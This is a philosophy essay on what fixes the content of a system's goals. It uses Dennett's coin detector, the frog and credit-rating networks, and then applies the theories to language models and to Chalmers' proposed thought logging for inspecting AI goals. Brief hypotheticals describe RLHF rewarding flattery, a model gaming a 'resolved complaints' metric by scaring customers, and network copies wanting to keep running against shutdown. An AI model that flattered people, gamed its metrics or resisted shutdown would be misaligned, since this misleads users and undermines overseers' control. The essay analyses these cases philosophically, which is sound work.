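Externalists, who hold that a system's goals depend partly on its surroundings, have to say which surroundings count. The relevant surroundings might be those in which people built or trained the system, those in which it works now, or those its users have in mind. These are usually the same until somebody moves the system. They can then differ, and when they do, externalists disagree about what it wants.

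### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes the coin detector of an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after the old slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a physical state, Q, and the machine releases a drink. In a loose sense, Q means "this is a genuine US quarter" and the detector can make mistakes. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into Q, and it occasionally rejects a good coin. The makers could build a better detector, but it would cost more than it saved.

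Suppose somebody ships the detector to Panama and installs it there. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design from the US quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so it too puts the detector into state Q. Which coins are now the errors? Dennett answers that they have swapped. In the US, a quarter-balboa is a kind of slug, and a detector that accepts one has made a mistake. In Panama, the US quarter is the slug and the quarter-balboa is the real thing, although nothing inside the detector has changed. (US coins are in fact legal tender in Panama and worth the same as the local ones, so we have to imagine an owner who can't spend them.)

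State Q resembles a belief because it registers what has dropped into the slot. The machine's goal, in the minimal sense that a thermostat has one, would be to get the right coin for each drink. If Q means "US quarter", the right coin is presumably a US quarter. In more complicated systems, though, knowing what the beliefs are about isn't enough to determine what the goals are.

On Dennett's view, the detector is for quarters only because its designers, builders, owners and users all intend it to be. This can't fully explain where content comes from in the first place, because intentions have content too. It also doesn't cover frogs, which have no designers or users. So philosophers have looked for rules that would assign content without mentioning anyone's intentions.

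### Historical theories

On a historical theory, what a detector represents depends on why detectors of its kind exist. The idea comes from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Karen Neander's definition, which is roughly that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. A part can have a function that it fails to perform, so a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is still supposed to secrete it. This is useful in a theory of content because a representation must be capable of being wrong.

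Historical theories differ over which facts about a system's past fix what its states represent. For Fred Dretske, a state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited the state to control some movement because the state indicated that condition. Millikan starts from the *consumer*, the part of the system that uses the state, and asks what had to be true in the past for the consumer to do its job. Shea asks which outcomes made the behaviour last, whether by natural selection, by keeping one individual alive or by learning from feedback.

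Desires fit these theories well. Under Papineau's rule, if selection favoured a state because it tended to produce a certain result, the state is a desire for that result. A belief gets its content from the condition under which acting on it succeeds. Both contents depend on the past, but the belief's comes from a condition that already held when the animal acted, and the desire's comes from what happened afterwards.

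American manufacturers kept making the two-bitser because it accepted US quarters, and moving it to Panama doesn't change that history. Every quarter-balboa it accepts there is therefore an error, and the machine fails to reach its goal even though its new owner is completely satisfied. If the owner keeps it *because* it takes quarter-balboas, a new history of selection begins. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed that recent selection fixes a function, since otherwise a penguin's flippers would be for flying. Their proposal gives a reason to think that the machine's goal will eventually change, but nobody has a principled way to say when.

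The two-bitser's manufacturers selected its design deliberately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of where content originally comes from can't rely on functions that depend on somebody's intentions. Strictly, then, a historical theorist should say that the two-bitser borrows its content from its makers. Trained networks are an intermediate case, because a mechanical procedure adjusts the weights but people choose the score it improves.

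### Informational and causal theories

A simpler rule, which doesn't depend on the past, is that a state represents whatever causes it. This can't be right as it stands. If you see crumpled paper blowing down a street and take it for a cat, the paper has caused your cat-representation. By this rule, the representation is then about cats *or* crumpled paper, so you have made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

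Some numbers for the two-bitser show how hard it is to escape. Suppose that out of every 1,000 objects that put an American machine into state Q, 990 are quarters and 10 are slugs. Then:

P(quarter | Q) = 990/1000 = 0.99

P(quarter or slug | Q) = 1000/1000 = 1

Dretske's early work required a probability of exactly 1 for one thing to indicate another. By that standard, Q indicates "quarter or slug", or more simply "disc of this size and weight". It indicates the same thing in Panama, where the machine's only possible error would be to enter state Q when there is no such disc. So the strictest informational rule keeps the content the same when the machine is moved, but it also means that accepting a slug is no longer a mistake.

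If we relax the rule and let a state represent its *usual* cause, slugs become errors again, but content also comes to depend on the local environment. In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, but it would no longer do so if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them. Under the relaxed rule, the two-bitser detects US quarters in the US and, from about the time that quarter-balboas become the usual cause, quarter-balboas in Panama. However, the cause is still more likely to be a "disc of this size and weight" than a "quarter", so the theorist needs some reason for preferring "quarter". One option is to count only the causes that operate when the system is working properly, but this requires an account of working properly, and the usual account appeals to the system's history.

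Informational theories have the most trouble with desires. Someone who wants a glass of water generally doesn't have one, so dehydration sets off the desire, not water. But dehydration isn't what the person wants. A theorist can reply that perception fixes what the representation of water is about, and that a desire for water uses the same representation in another role. That seems plausible for people, who can use one concept in both beliefs and desires. The two-bitser has no reusable representation of a quarter, so on this account it has something like beliefs but no goals.

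### Use-based theories

The obvious alternative is to look at a state's effects instead of its causes. Chalmers gives the classic rule for desires, which is roughly that a system wants p if it acts in a way that will bring about p when its beliefs are true. Unlike the informational rule, this one was made for desires, but it requires a separate account of the content of beliefs.

What the two-bitser wants depends on what Q means. If Q means "US quarter" and is true, releasing a drink exchanges it for a US quarter, so the machine wants that exchange. If Q means "quarter-balboa", it wants quarter-balboas, and if Q means "disc of this size and weight", it wants discs. All three pairs of belief and desire predict the same movements. Chalmers notes that use-based theories often leave this kind of indeterminacy, that informational theories are weak on abstract concepts such as democracy, and that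 philosophers increasingly combine the two. In a combined theory, the moved machine's goal follows the content of Q. The machine comes to want quarter-balboas once they are the usual cause of Q, and a chance duplicate standing next to it wants them too.

Another objection is that an action has many results at once. The two-bitser vending machine also warms the room and runs down its own stock, and by the original rule it wants both. A natural repair is to ask whether the system would act differently if its action stopped producing the result. A thermostat would, because it runs the heater for longer when a window is open. The two-bitser would not, because it would go on releasing drinks even if its owner replaced the cash box with a hole in the floor. On the repaired rule, then, only the thermostat has a goal. That seems reasonable, but it depends on not counting the owner as part of the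 machine, since the owner would notice the missing money.

### Structural correspondence

Some representations work like maps. In a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain, neurons called place cells each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the relations among the cells mirror the relations among the places. On a structural theory, a set of states represents a set of things if it mirrors them in this way and the system's success depends on the mirroring.

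That last condition is essential because mirroring is extremely common. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives an example in which activity in a frog's brain happens to mirror the distances among some asteroids in a distant galaxy. Nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. Following Shea, Williams sets two tests. First, later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. Slight differences in the colour of neurons fail this test, since nothing in the brain reacts to them. Second, the system must do better at its task when the match is closer, and the asteroid example fails this test.

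State Q on its own has almost no structure. But suppose the vending machine also keeps a running total, with internal states for 25, 50 and 75. These mirror the number of cents a customer has paid in the US, and the number of centésimos (hundredths of a balboa) in Panama. The match is perfect in both countries, so we can't use it to determine which currency the machine represents. For that we need to know what counts as success, which the structural theory doesn't specify.

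A map doesn't provide the goal. A rat may use its place cells to find the shortest route to food, but the same map would serve a rat that wanted to avoid the food. Something besides the map has to mark the destination, and we need one of the other theories to explain what makes that mark a goal.

### Interpretive theories

On an interpretive theory, such as Dennett's own, a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation assigns it. The interpreter assigns both together, choosing a set that makes the system's behaviour as reasonable as possible. The interpretation of the two-bitser has to fit the people who use it, so it changes when a Panamanian owner takes over the machine.

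Dennett applies the same rule to people. In his example, a tribe has a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane. When we show them acetylene, a related gas, they call it "glug". Dennett doubts that there is a fact about whether this is a mistake, though Putnam's argument suggests there must be. Nothing in the tribe's past behaviour or present dispositions favours "methane" over "gaseous hydrocarbon" as the meaning of "glug". They will have to pick one once we teach them chemistry, but he sees no reason to think they had already picked.

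Many philosophers find this hard to accept. If you believe there is milk in the fridge, that seems to be a fact about you, however anyone interprets you. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts that there may be no fact that decides between rival attributions, but objects that Dennett puts too few limits on interpretation. Dennett can reply that interpreters don't get to decide how well an interpretation predicts. This answers the worry about milk, because if someone walks to the fridge with a bowl of cereal, no rival interpretation will predict the person's behaviour nearly as well. It doesn't help with the two-bitser, whose behaviour we can predict equally well on several interpretations.

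The table applies all five rules. The duplicate in the last column formed by chance in Panama and is about to accept its first coin.

| Theory | Before the move, the machine wants | Just after the move | Chance duplicate in Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | US quarters | Still US quarters, until somebody keeps it for taking quarter-balboas | Nothing |
| Informational or causal (usual cause) | US quarters, if it has a goal at all | Quarter-balboas, once they are the usual cause | Quarter-balboas, on the same condition |
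| Use-based, with beliefs fixed by usual causes | US quarters | Quarter-balboas, once they are the usual cause | Quarter-balboas, on the same condition |
| Structural correspondence | No verdict without a standard of success | No verdict without a standard of success | No verdict without a standard of success |
| Interpretive | US quarters | Quarter-balboas, if that is what the new owner uses it for | The same |

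### The frog

A well-known example suggests that a state's history can be compatible with several contents, even though the historical row looks the most definite. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. In the wild most of these are flies, and eating them kept the frog's ancestors alive. If an experimenter flicks dark pellets past the frog, it snaps at those too. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the state that triggers the snap represents.

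| What the state represents | Snapping at a lead pellet | Snapping at a pellet of minced beef |
|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Food | Mistake | Correct |
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake |

When an ancestor's snap succeeded, the thing it caught was usually all three, so past successes don't distinguish them. Shea replies that not all three explain the success. Snapping at small dark things became established because those things were nutritious, and it would never have spread if they had been bits of grit. Darkness is therefore not part of what is represented, and snapping at the lead pellet is a mistake.

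This is a good reply, but it leaves both "fly" and "food" as possible contents. The frog's success also has a two-part explanation. Its ancestors noticed flies because they were small, dark and moving, and benefited from eating them because they were food. If food had been large and pale, this way of snapping wouldn't have spread. Neander starts from what the frogs noticed and prefers the content "small, dark, moving thing", while Millikan starts from what benefited them and prefers "food". The choice seems to depend partly on whether one is trying to explain how the frog's eye works or how frogs survive.

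The content of the frog's *desire* is uncertain in another way. Snapping put flies in frogs' mouths and food in their stomachs, which kept them alive and helped them reproduce. Selection favoured snapping because of this whole chain of effects. A historical theorist has to say which of these effects the frog wants, and reproduction is not an attractive answer.

Dretske found the same difficulty in some bacteria that live in the sea. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria are then misrepresenting where the mud is if the magnets are there to indicate mud, but the magnets are working perfectly if they are there to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents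 a thing, rather than the signals by which it detects that thing, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the signals a creature could learn to use over its whole life still form a finite list, and that list would fit just as well as the thing itself.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, thinks the trouble comes from using an animal's past to determine what its states represent. During learning, a bird's internal state might correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. If Dretske requires a perfect correlation, his theory implies that the bird made no mistakes while learning, which is false of real animals. If he accepts a weaker one, all four candidates qualify. Buckner proposes that a state represents whatever the animal tends to track better as it learns by noticing and correcting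 its failed predictions. A bird that spits out a pellet and looks more carefully next time is learning to track prey. If a frog never learns to tell pellets from prey, its state represents only something like small dark specks.

Buckner's rule concerns what an animal tends to learn, and it can have that tendency today even if it dies tonight. This answers the objection that an animal's present thoughts shouldn't depend on a future it may not live to see. A more serious limitation is that the theory applies only to learners, which excludes the two-bitser because it never detects its errors in either country.

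### Which part of a chatbot's past counts

A historical theory is difficult to apply to a language model because the model has several histories, although their being well documented should help. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, and then they or their customers may fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task). Once it is in use, each conversation gives it new instructions.

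Iwan Williams applies Shea's rule to the early stages with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news barely spreads and nobody retrains the model. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word, since most people still write "Warsaw".

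In pretraining, a model learns to predict the likeliest word, and whether that word makes a sentence false makes no difference to the training. Williams therefore concludes that a model with only this training has the task of predicting words and succeeds when it says "Warsaw". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to imitate their preferences, and developers use its ratings to adjust the language model. Developers may tell the raters to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless. False answers then tend to lose these comparisons *because* they are false, so a model with this training fails when it says "Warsaw".

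The raters in this story haven't heard the news either, however, and would have preferred "Warsaw". During training, answers that were true, answers that raters believed and answers that the reward model scored highly were mostly the same answers. This is the frog's problem again. Williams could reply as Shea does: raters generally believed the true answers because they were true, so truth helps to explain why the habit of giving them became established. That works for capitals, which are easy to look up. For questions on which raters share a mistake, or simply like being agreed with, their approval explains the reward and truth doesn't. A historical theorist should then say that a flattering model is succeeding. (Researchers have deliberately trained agents in settings where two goals coincide, to see which one the agents pursue when the goals come apart.)

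Suppose a travel company fine-tunes the model on hotel bookings. It makes more sense to take one behaviour at a time and ask which stage of training would have removed it if its results had been different than to count only the most recent stage. Pretraining would have removed bad grammar, human feedback would have removed rude answers, and the company's training would have removed double bookings. One set of weights could then have several goals that date from different stages. If only the most recent stage counted, the model's single goal would be to make bookings, and it would have no goal when somebody asked it about Poland. Williams, however, assigns a task to the system as a whole, and it isn't obvious how to combine the goals of separate behaviours into one task.

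The present conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so it involves no selection. Still, it would be odd if the model's goals had nothing to do with what its user had just asked for. Millikan's account can explain the connection. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If the animal sits on a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever met, its skin is supposed to turn that shade, even though selection never favoured it in particular. Similarly, if training rewarded the model for doing what users ask, then its goal in this conversation is to do what *this* user asks.

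### Maps made from text

The other theories give different accounts of the same model. An informational theorist has to allow for the fact that a chatbot's states respond to words, and that people often use the word "coconut" when no coconut is present, because they are planning, remembering or making something up. On a use-based theory, we can test what a state represents by intervening on it. Chalmers mentions experiments in which researchers amplify a pattern of activations and, if the model then starts talking about cats, take this as evidence that the pattern represents cats.

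Structural theorists have the most data. Several groups have found that activations mirror things outside the text, such as the similarities among colours and the order of historical events. Iwan Williams warns that the mirroring might be indirect. The way people use colour words also mirrors the similarities among colours, so a model that had mapped only the words would look like one that had mapped the colours.

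Two experiments bear on his tests. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", some of its layers add a particular vector to the activations. Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" tended to make it produce "Beijing". This is some evidence that the model's processing responds to relations among its states, although the addition had no effect in 37% of cases. Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in the activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at identifying which country the city was in. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only slightly.

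Success there seems to depend on a match with the real world. But neither of Chen's models had received human feedback, so on Williams's view their task was to give the likeliest word, and scoring them on true answers used the wrong standard. He proposes a better test, in which an experimenter shifts the model's internal map either towards the real capitals or towards the most common pairings, and sees which change improves its performance more. The two differ because people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Performance would mean giving probable words for a model with only pretraining, and true answers for one with human feedback. So two models with the same internal map might represent different things because people had trained them differently.

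### Lucie's credit rating

Text is a difficult case because it is so far removed from what it is about. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a network called SmartCredit that rates people's creditworthiness. Its output about one person is "Lucie is high risk". The English wording doesn't show that the output means what an English speaker would mean by it, because the programmers could have attached any label to the number the network produces.

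In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever adapt externalism to AI. Philosophers developed their theories of reference for human speakers, so those theories include things that a credit-rating network like SmartCredit may lack, such as intentions. Cappelen and Dever replace the parts peculiar to humans with something more general. For example, on a theory where content is whatever makes the best sense of a speaker's perceptions and actions, one might replace the perceptions and actions with the network's input and output data. In Kripke's account of names, somebody first ties a name to a thing and others pass it on. For SmartCredit, training can make the first connection, so that "high risk" stands for the property that training tied to that output.

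The training may not settle which property that is. Suppose the bank trained the network on old records, marking everyone who had missed three payments as high risk. In those records, the same people may also be the ones who lost their jobs and the ones a certain loan officer disliked. This is a version of the frog's problem, and Cappelen and Dever discuss the problems that labelling and scoring make for their account. Here we can also appeal to the purpose the bank's staff had in choosing the label, but then SmartCredit's content is borrowed from its designers and users, as in Dennett's account.

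Suppose a bank's network is copied from Oslo to Austin. If training alone determines what its output represents, the output still represents the same property in Austin. But the spending patterns that go with missed payments in Oslo might go with nothing in particular in Austin. We would then want to say that the copy is wrong about its Texan customers. On a theory based only on present causes, it would instead be right about something nobody cares about, perhaps that these customers shop like Norwegians who miss payments. This is a strong point in favour of the training-based theory. However, reference can also shift over time, as it can with human names. If the Austin bank checks the ratings against its own records for years, and keeps the network because some adjusted version of the ratings works there, they may come to represent what the bank uses them to measure.

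SmartCredit might have content without having goals. Cappelen and Dever expect that the AI systems we are familiar with have "nothing like desires", although they serve ours. We could still say that SmartCredit has a goal, such as accurate ratings, in the undemanding sense in which a thermostat has one. Under the repaired use-based rule, it would not have even that goal, because its weights are fixed and it outputs a rating without getting any feedback about what happened to Lucie.

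### Training or deployment

The Oslo case supports the view that the training environment fixes what a machine wants, while the Panama case supports the view that the deployment environment does. The cases differ partly because the two-bitser works well after its move and the credit network doesn't. We need the old standard to call a moved system's behaviour a failure, but that standard seems pedantic when the system succeeds at something new. It seems more pedantic the longer the two-bitser's owner uses it to collect quarter-balboas.

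A historical theory can let both training and deployment help determine what a network wants, because deployment becomes part of the network's history. After somebody copies a network to a new setting but before anyone evaluates it there, training is the only selection it has undergone, so training is the better guide to what would count as success. Once people keep or retrain the network because of how it performs in the new setting, that setting also helps determine what it wants. How quickly the content then changes is a separate problem.

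This compromise identifies which events to look at, but not which single outcome they favoured. It is also little help in predicting what the system will do next. An engineer in Panama can work out what the two-bitser will accept without knowing where it was made.

What fixes content may also differ between kinds of system. Cappelen and Dever point out that externalism is true of human languages partly because of how humans behave, for instance in accepting correction from experts. An internalist theory might apply to the language of speakers who never accepted such correction. By the same reasoning, the content of an AI system's outputs might depend on something that has no counterpart in people. They suggest that the meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend on how Common Crawl, the archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores web pages.

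The danger is that any rule for assigning content would be acceptable. Somebody could claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because that is what quartz crystals in its upper left corner mean in the language of rocks. Cappelen and Dever answer that a proposed rule has to explain why the thing it assigns is *content*, by showing that it serves the purposes we need content for, such as letting us judge whether an action was reasonable. Appealing to the crystals serves none of these purposes, but appealing to SmartCredit's training serves some, since it gives Lucie grounds to complain that the rating was wrong.

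## What the internals fix without the surroundings

Internalists can accept that Oscar and Twin Oscar want different liquids, as long as the twins' desires also share a narrow content. If a network's goals also have narrow content, its weights fix that content, so every copy has it. It is hard, though, to say what the shared content is.

Fodor's objection to externalism, that twins act alike from the same causes, is also an argument for narrow content. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger, because a fair comparison puts both people in the same place. Oscar and Twin Oscar would do the same things if they were in the same place, so they must share whatever it is about their desires that drives their behaviour. Burge replies that an organ that pumps waste could be so like a heart that a surgeon could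 swap the two, and biologists would still have reason to distinguish them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

A puzzle of Saul Kripke's gives a better reason. Pierre grows up in France believing that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, picks up English without translating, finds the place ugly, and never realises that it is the same city. Suppose he also wants to live in Londres and to get out of London. On a list of his wide goals, he wants to live in a city and to leave it, which makes him look confused, although he has made no error of reasoning. A software agent could be in the same position if one customer had two account numbers, and it set out to give the first account a refund and close the second. To understand what the agent will do next, we need to know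 how the customer appears in its records, and wide content leaves that out. (Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world according to Pierre, but doubts that this description would be narrow.)

### A function from surroundings to outcomes

Fodor and Stephen White defined narrow content by the job it does. The twins share something that yields a desire for H₂O on Earth and a desire for XYZ on Twin Earth. So Fodor and White took narrow content to be a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that assigns one output to each input. The inputs are contexts and the outputs are wide contents. For the goal "get water":

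f(surroundings with H₂O) = the thinker gets H₂O

f(surroundings with XYZ) = the thinker gets XYZ

A context has to include both where the thinker acquired the concept and where the thinker is now, because a sudden trip to Twin Earth doesn't immediately change what Oscar wants.

For the temperature controller u = 0.5(20 − x), we can write down the whole function. Let s(w) be the reading that the sensor gives when the world is in condition w, and suppose that a positive output pushes the reading up. Then:

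F(s) = every condition w for which s(w) = 20

F gives rooms at 20 °C when the controller's sensor is a Celsius thermometer, rooms at 20 °F when it is a Fahrenheit thermometer, and tanks at 20 units when it is a pressure gauge. Every copy of the controller has the same F, whatever its sensor.

For anything more complicated, the function is hard to state. Fodor admitted that no English phrase means exactly what the twins share, because English words have wide contents. The definition also doesn't tell us how to find the function for a particular state, and it allows functions that no mind could compute. Finally, the definition relies on a theory of wide content. If a bank copies a network from Oslo to Austin, a historical theorist and an informational theorist will disagree about what the network wants in Austin, so they will also disagree about which function it has. Two people could therefore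 read the same weights correctly and report different narrow goals.

### The clear liquid around here

A description is an easier way to state a narrow goal. Oscar and Twin Oscar both want the clear, drinkable liquid around here, and "around here" picks out a different liquid for each of them. But some of the words in the description may have wide contents too. On a stranger Twin Earth, people might use "liquid" for very fine powders. We could replace "liquid" with a further description, but the words in that description might have the same problem, and it isn't clear that the process would ever end.

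*The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) treats such descriptions as approximations and defines narrow content in terms of scenarios. A *scenario* is a complete way the world might be, as far as anyone could tell by reasoning alone, with a marker for which individual is the thinker and what time it is. The marker is necessary because, in a universe with both planets, even a complete description would not tell Oscar which one he was on. A thought's narrow content is how it divides scenarios into those that support it and those that rule it out. Where a scenario falls depends on what the thinker should conclude if it turned out to be actual. If Oscar learned that the stuff in the lakes had always been XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water.

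Chalmers defines this for beliefs and similar thoughts, but we can extend it to goals. The goal of having a glass of water is met in a scenario if the thought "my glass contains water" is true there.

| Liquid in the lakes around the thinker | Liquid in the glass | Wide goal: H₂O | Wide goal: XYZ | Shared narrow goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | Success | Failure | Success |
| H₂O | XYZ | Failure | Success | Failure |
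| XYZ | XYZ | Failure | Success | Success |
| XYZ | H₂O | Success | Failure | Failure |
| H₂O | Sulphuric acid | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The narrow goal matches the goal for H₂O when the lakes contain H₂O, and the goal for XYZ when they contain XYZ. In the second row, someone has put XYZ in a glass on Earth, and even the narrow goal fails. So a narrow goal isn't simply a less demanding one. If Oscar wanted only something drinkable, his goal would have a different narrow content and would succeed in every row except the last.

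This method asks what a thinker should conclude, so it is unclear how it applies to cats, let alone to a controller with one rule. Ned Block and Stalnaker also questioned, against a related theory, what we should hold fixed while we vary the surroundings. If we hold fixed only the physical state that carries Oscar's belief that water is wet, there are possible worlds in which that state means that dogs have fur. Anyone who counts only a network's architecture and weights as its internals has to hold fixed only the physical state in the same way. With a different interface, the network from the household robot might be controlling a train, and "the clear liquid around here" would describe nothing it was trying to get. All copies of the network share at most a goal about their input numbers.

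The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree. The stranger the surroundings we have to imagine to find a duplicate that lacks a content, the narrower that content is. A duplicate on Twin Earth lacks the content of "water", but a duplicate would lack the content of "the clear liquid around here" only in odder surroundings. If an inspector can rule out those odder surroundings, the description is narrow enough for every copy that is likely to exist. Some parts of a goal don't need this allowance, since, as Chalmers notes in *Twenty-First Excursus*, "water" is open to Twin Earth cases but "zero" is not. So if a coding agent wants zero failed tests, the inspector has to worry only about what counts as a failed test.

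### The world a system is suited to

In *Beyond Belief* (1982), Dennett proposed looking at how a system works and asking which environment would suit it perfectly. He called that environment the system's *notional world*. His proposal doesn't require the system to reason about hypotheses.

The robot whose job is to keep a tank full of water looks for something transparent with a shiny surface, carries its bucket level, and returns later if a tap is dry. An engineer who found the robot in a crate could work out that it belongs in a world where a clear liquid comes out of taps and spills easily. Both H₂O and XYZ fit that description, so the robot's narrow goal is to keep the tank full of whatever behaves that way.

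But a system can be suited to a fact without representing it. A baby jerks its hand away from anything hot, which suits it to a world in which heat damages skin, but this doesn't mean the baby believes that heat damages skin. Chalmers makes a similar point about Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A model can flatter people without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept of it. Dennett's rule can also give the wrong content. Someone who believes that a murderer is after them would do best in a world with no murderer. Stalnaker suggests that Dennett must have meant the worlds a creature is best prepared to *cope* with, but then a course in martial arts could give people beliefs about attackers.

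The controller has a different problem. Its ideal environment has a heater twice as powerful as the one it was made for. If each unit of output changes the reading by k units, each step multiplies the gap between the reading and 20 by 1 − 0.5k. With the engineer's heater, k is 1 and the gap halves at each step. If k is 2, the reading reaches 20 in a single step. If k is more than 4, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

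This calculation also assumed that reaching 20 is success. If the device is for getting away from 20, the reversed heater (k = −1) suits it much better. So we need a standard of success before we can identify the notional world. We might use survival for an animal. The obvious standard for a network is the score its developers used in training, but that score is outside the network, so the weights alone don't fix a notional world that depends on it.

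### What an inspector could report

Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to build *thought logging* systems, which would list an AI system's goals and beliefs as it works. If externalism is true, the log may depend on facts outside the system. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this: add those facts, log only narrow content (content that the internals alone fix), or combine the two.

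Adding facts about the environment would let the inspector name the outcome the model is pursuing, which is what most people want to know. Chalmers concedes that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and that some of them may be unknown. For the model that maximises resolved complaints, the inspector would need each company's definition of "resolved", and would have to check again whenever a company changed it. A developer with ten thousand business customers might just manage that, but one who publishes the weights for anyone to download could not. The inspector would also have to decide whether the relevant facts are about training or deployment, and theories of representation differ on that.

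If the inspector settles for narrow content, one examination of the weights could cover every copy. The inspector might report that the model tries to maximise the number of complaints that count as resolved by its operator's definition. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. Here it would be enough to predict that the model will look up the definition, but not to determine whether the goal is harmless. If the operator counts a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing, the model could succeed by frightening customers away.

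The mixture uses environmental facts where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. Chalmers says this usually loses little explanatory power. That is plausible for water, since hardly anyone will move a robot to a place with a different clear liquid. It is riskier for a description like "the person in charge", which refers to somebody else if a thief steals the weights. An inspector would probably choose the mixture, but their report would have to mark which entries could change when the model moves, so that readers don't mistake a fact about the model's first customer for a fact about the model.

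All of these options assume that the inspector can find the goals. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals, because training requires examples with known answers, and nobody has an independent record of a network's goals.

### Copies that each want to keep running

One entry in Chalmers's sample log is "Goal: I win this game of chess." If two copies of a program play each other, that entry could appear in both logs, but only one copy can achieve its goal.

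Suppose two copies of a network, A and B, run on separate machines and receive the same message, that one of the two machines will shut down tonight. Their activations match, and each copy has the goal of keeping itself running. But different outcomes would satisfy them, because A's continued operation would satisfy A's goal and not B's.

The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a sentence's *character* from its *content*. The content is what somebody says with the sentence in a given situation, and the character is the rule that takes us from the situation to that content. "I am hungry" always has the same character, because "I" always refers to the speaker. But its content is that Oscar is hungry when Oscar says it, and that Twin Oscar is hungry when Twin Oscar does. Similarly, the goals of A and B have the same character but different contents. Fodor's function is much like a character.

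We can't replace the "I" with a name. Chalmers gives an example based on a problem that John Perry raised in 1979. People who believe "I am in danger" will try to escape, but if they believe only that a certain person is in danger, without realising that they are that person, they might do something else. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes seeing a man with an ink-stained collar and thinking "his collar is stained", without noticing that he is looking at his own reflection. In the same way, a copy could have a full inventory of its data centre, know that machine 7 will shut down tonight, and want to stay on, but do nothing because it doesn't know that it is on machine 7.

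Turner explains that Lewis took the things we believe and desire to be properties. On this view, to want to keep running is to want the property of keeping running. A and B then want the same thing, just as two hungry people both want to eat. So whether they have the same goal depends on whether we identify a goal with a property or with an outcome. The two descriptions are compatible, but an inspector would need to know the outcomes to tell whether A and B would compete.

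The internalist has a strong case here, because an inspector who has found the shared rule only needs to know which copy they are looking at to work out what it wants. The rule also contains information that a phrase like "self-preservation" leaves out.

| Rule in the shared weights | What A wants | What B wants |
|---|---|---|
| That I keep running | A keeps running | B keeps running |
| That some copy of these weights keeps running | At least one copy keeps running | At least one copy keeps running |
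| That the copy on machine 7 keeps running | The copy on machine 7 keeps running | The copy on machine 7 keeps running |

Copies with the first rule may fight over the last machine. Copies with the second rule have no reason to fight, and a copy with the third might give up its own machine to save the other. It may also be unclear what a chatbot's "I" means. A person is one body with one stream of thought, but a chatbot's "I" could mean a single conversation or the weights that a million conversations share. If it means the weights, the first rule gives A and B the same outcome after all.

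Sharing a character is sometimes the wrong goal. If a person wants "us" to flourish and an AI system copies that rule, the system may want AI systems to flourish.

### Whether a function is already a goal

Fodor saw that his functions might not deserve the name "content". Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar both think "Lake Superior is full of water", and the lake is in fact full of XYZ. Only Twin Oscar is right, so what they share does not determine whether they are right. Similarly, a function from environments to goals is not itself a goal, just as a function from countries to capitals is not a city. The controller's F determines what would satisfy the controller once we choose a sensor, but while the controller is still in its box, no particular outcome would satisfy it.

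Chalmers replies that narrow content has truth conditions of its own. In the table about the glass of water, the narrow goal either succeeds or fails in every row. Each row includes the surroundings, but that doesn't seem to matter for copies A and B, since nobody would say that A has no goal until we find out which copy it is.

The reply is less convincing for the boxed controller. With A, the only missing fact is which individual has the goal, whereas we don't even know whether the controller's numbers measure temperature or pressure. So the function looks most like a goal when the only missing facts are who the agent is, where it is and what time it is. A network that comes with a camera and a keyboard is closer to that case than a bare file of weights.

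### Mirror Man

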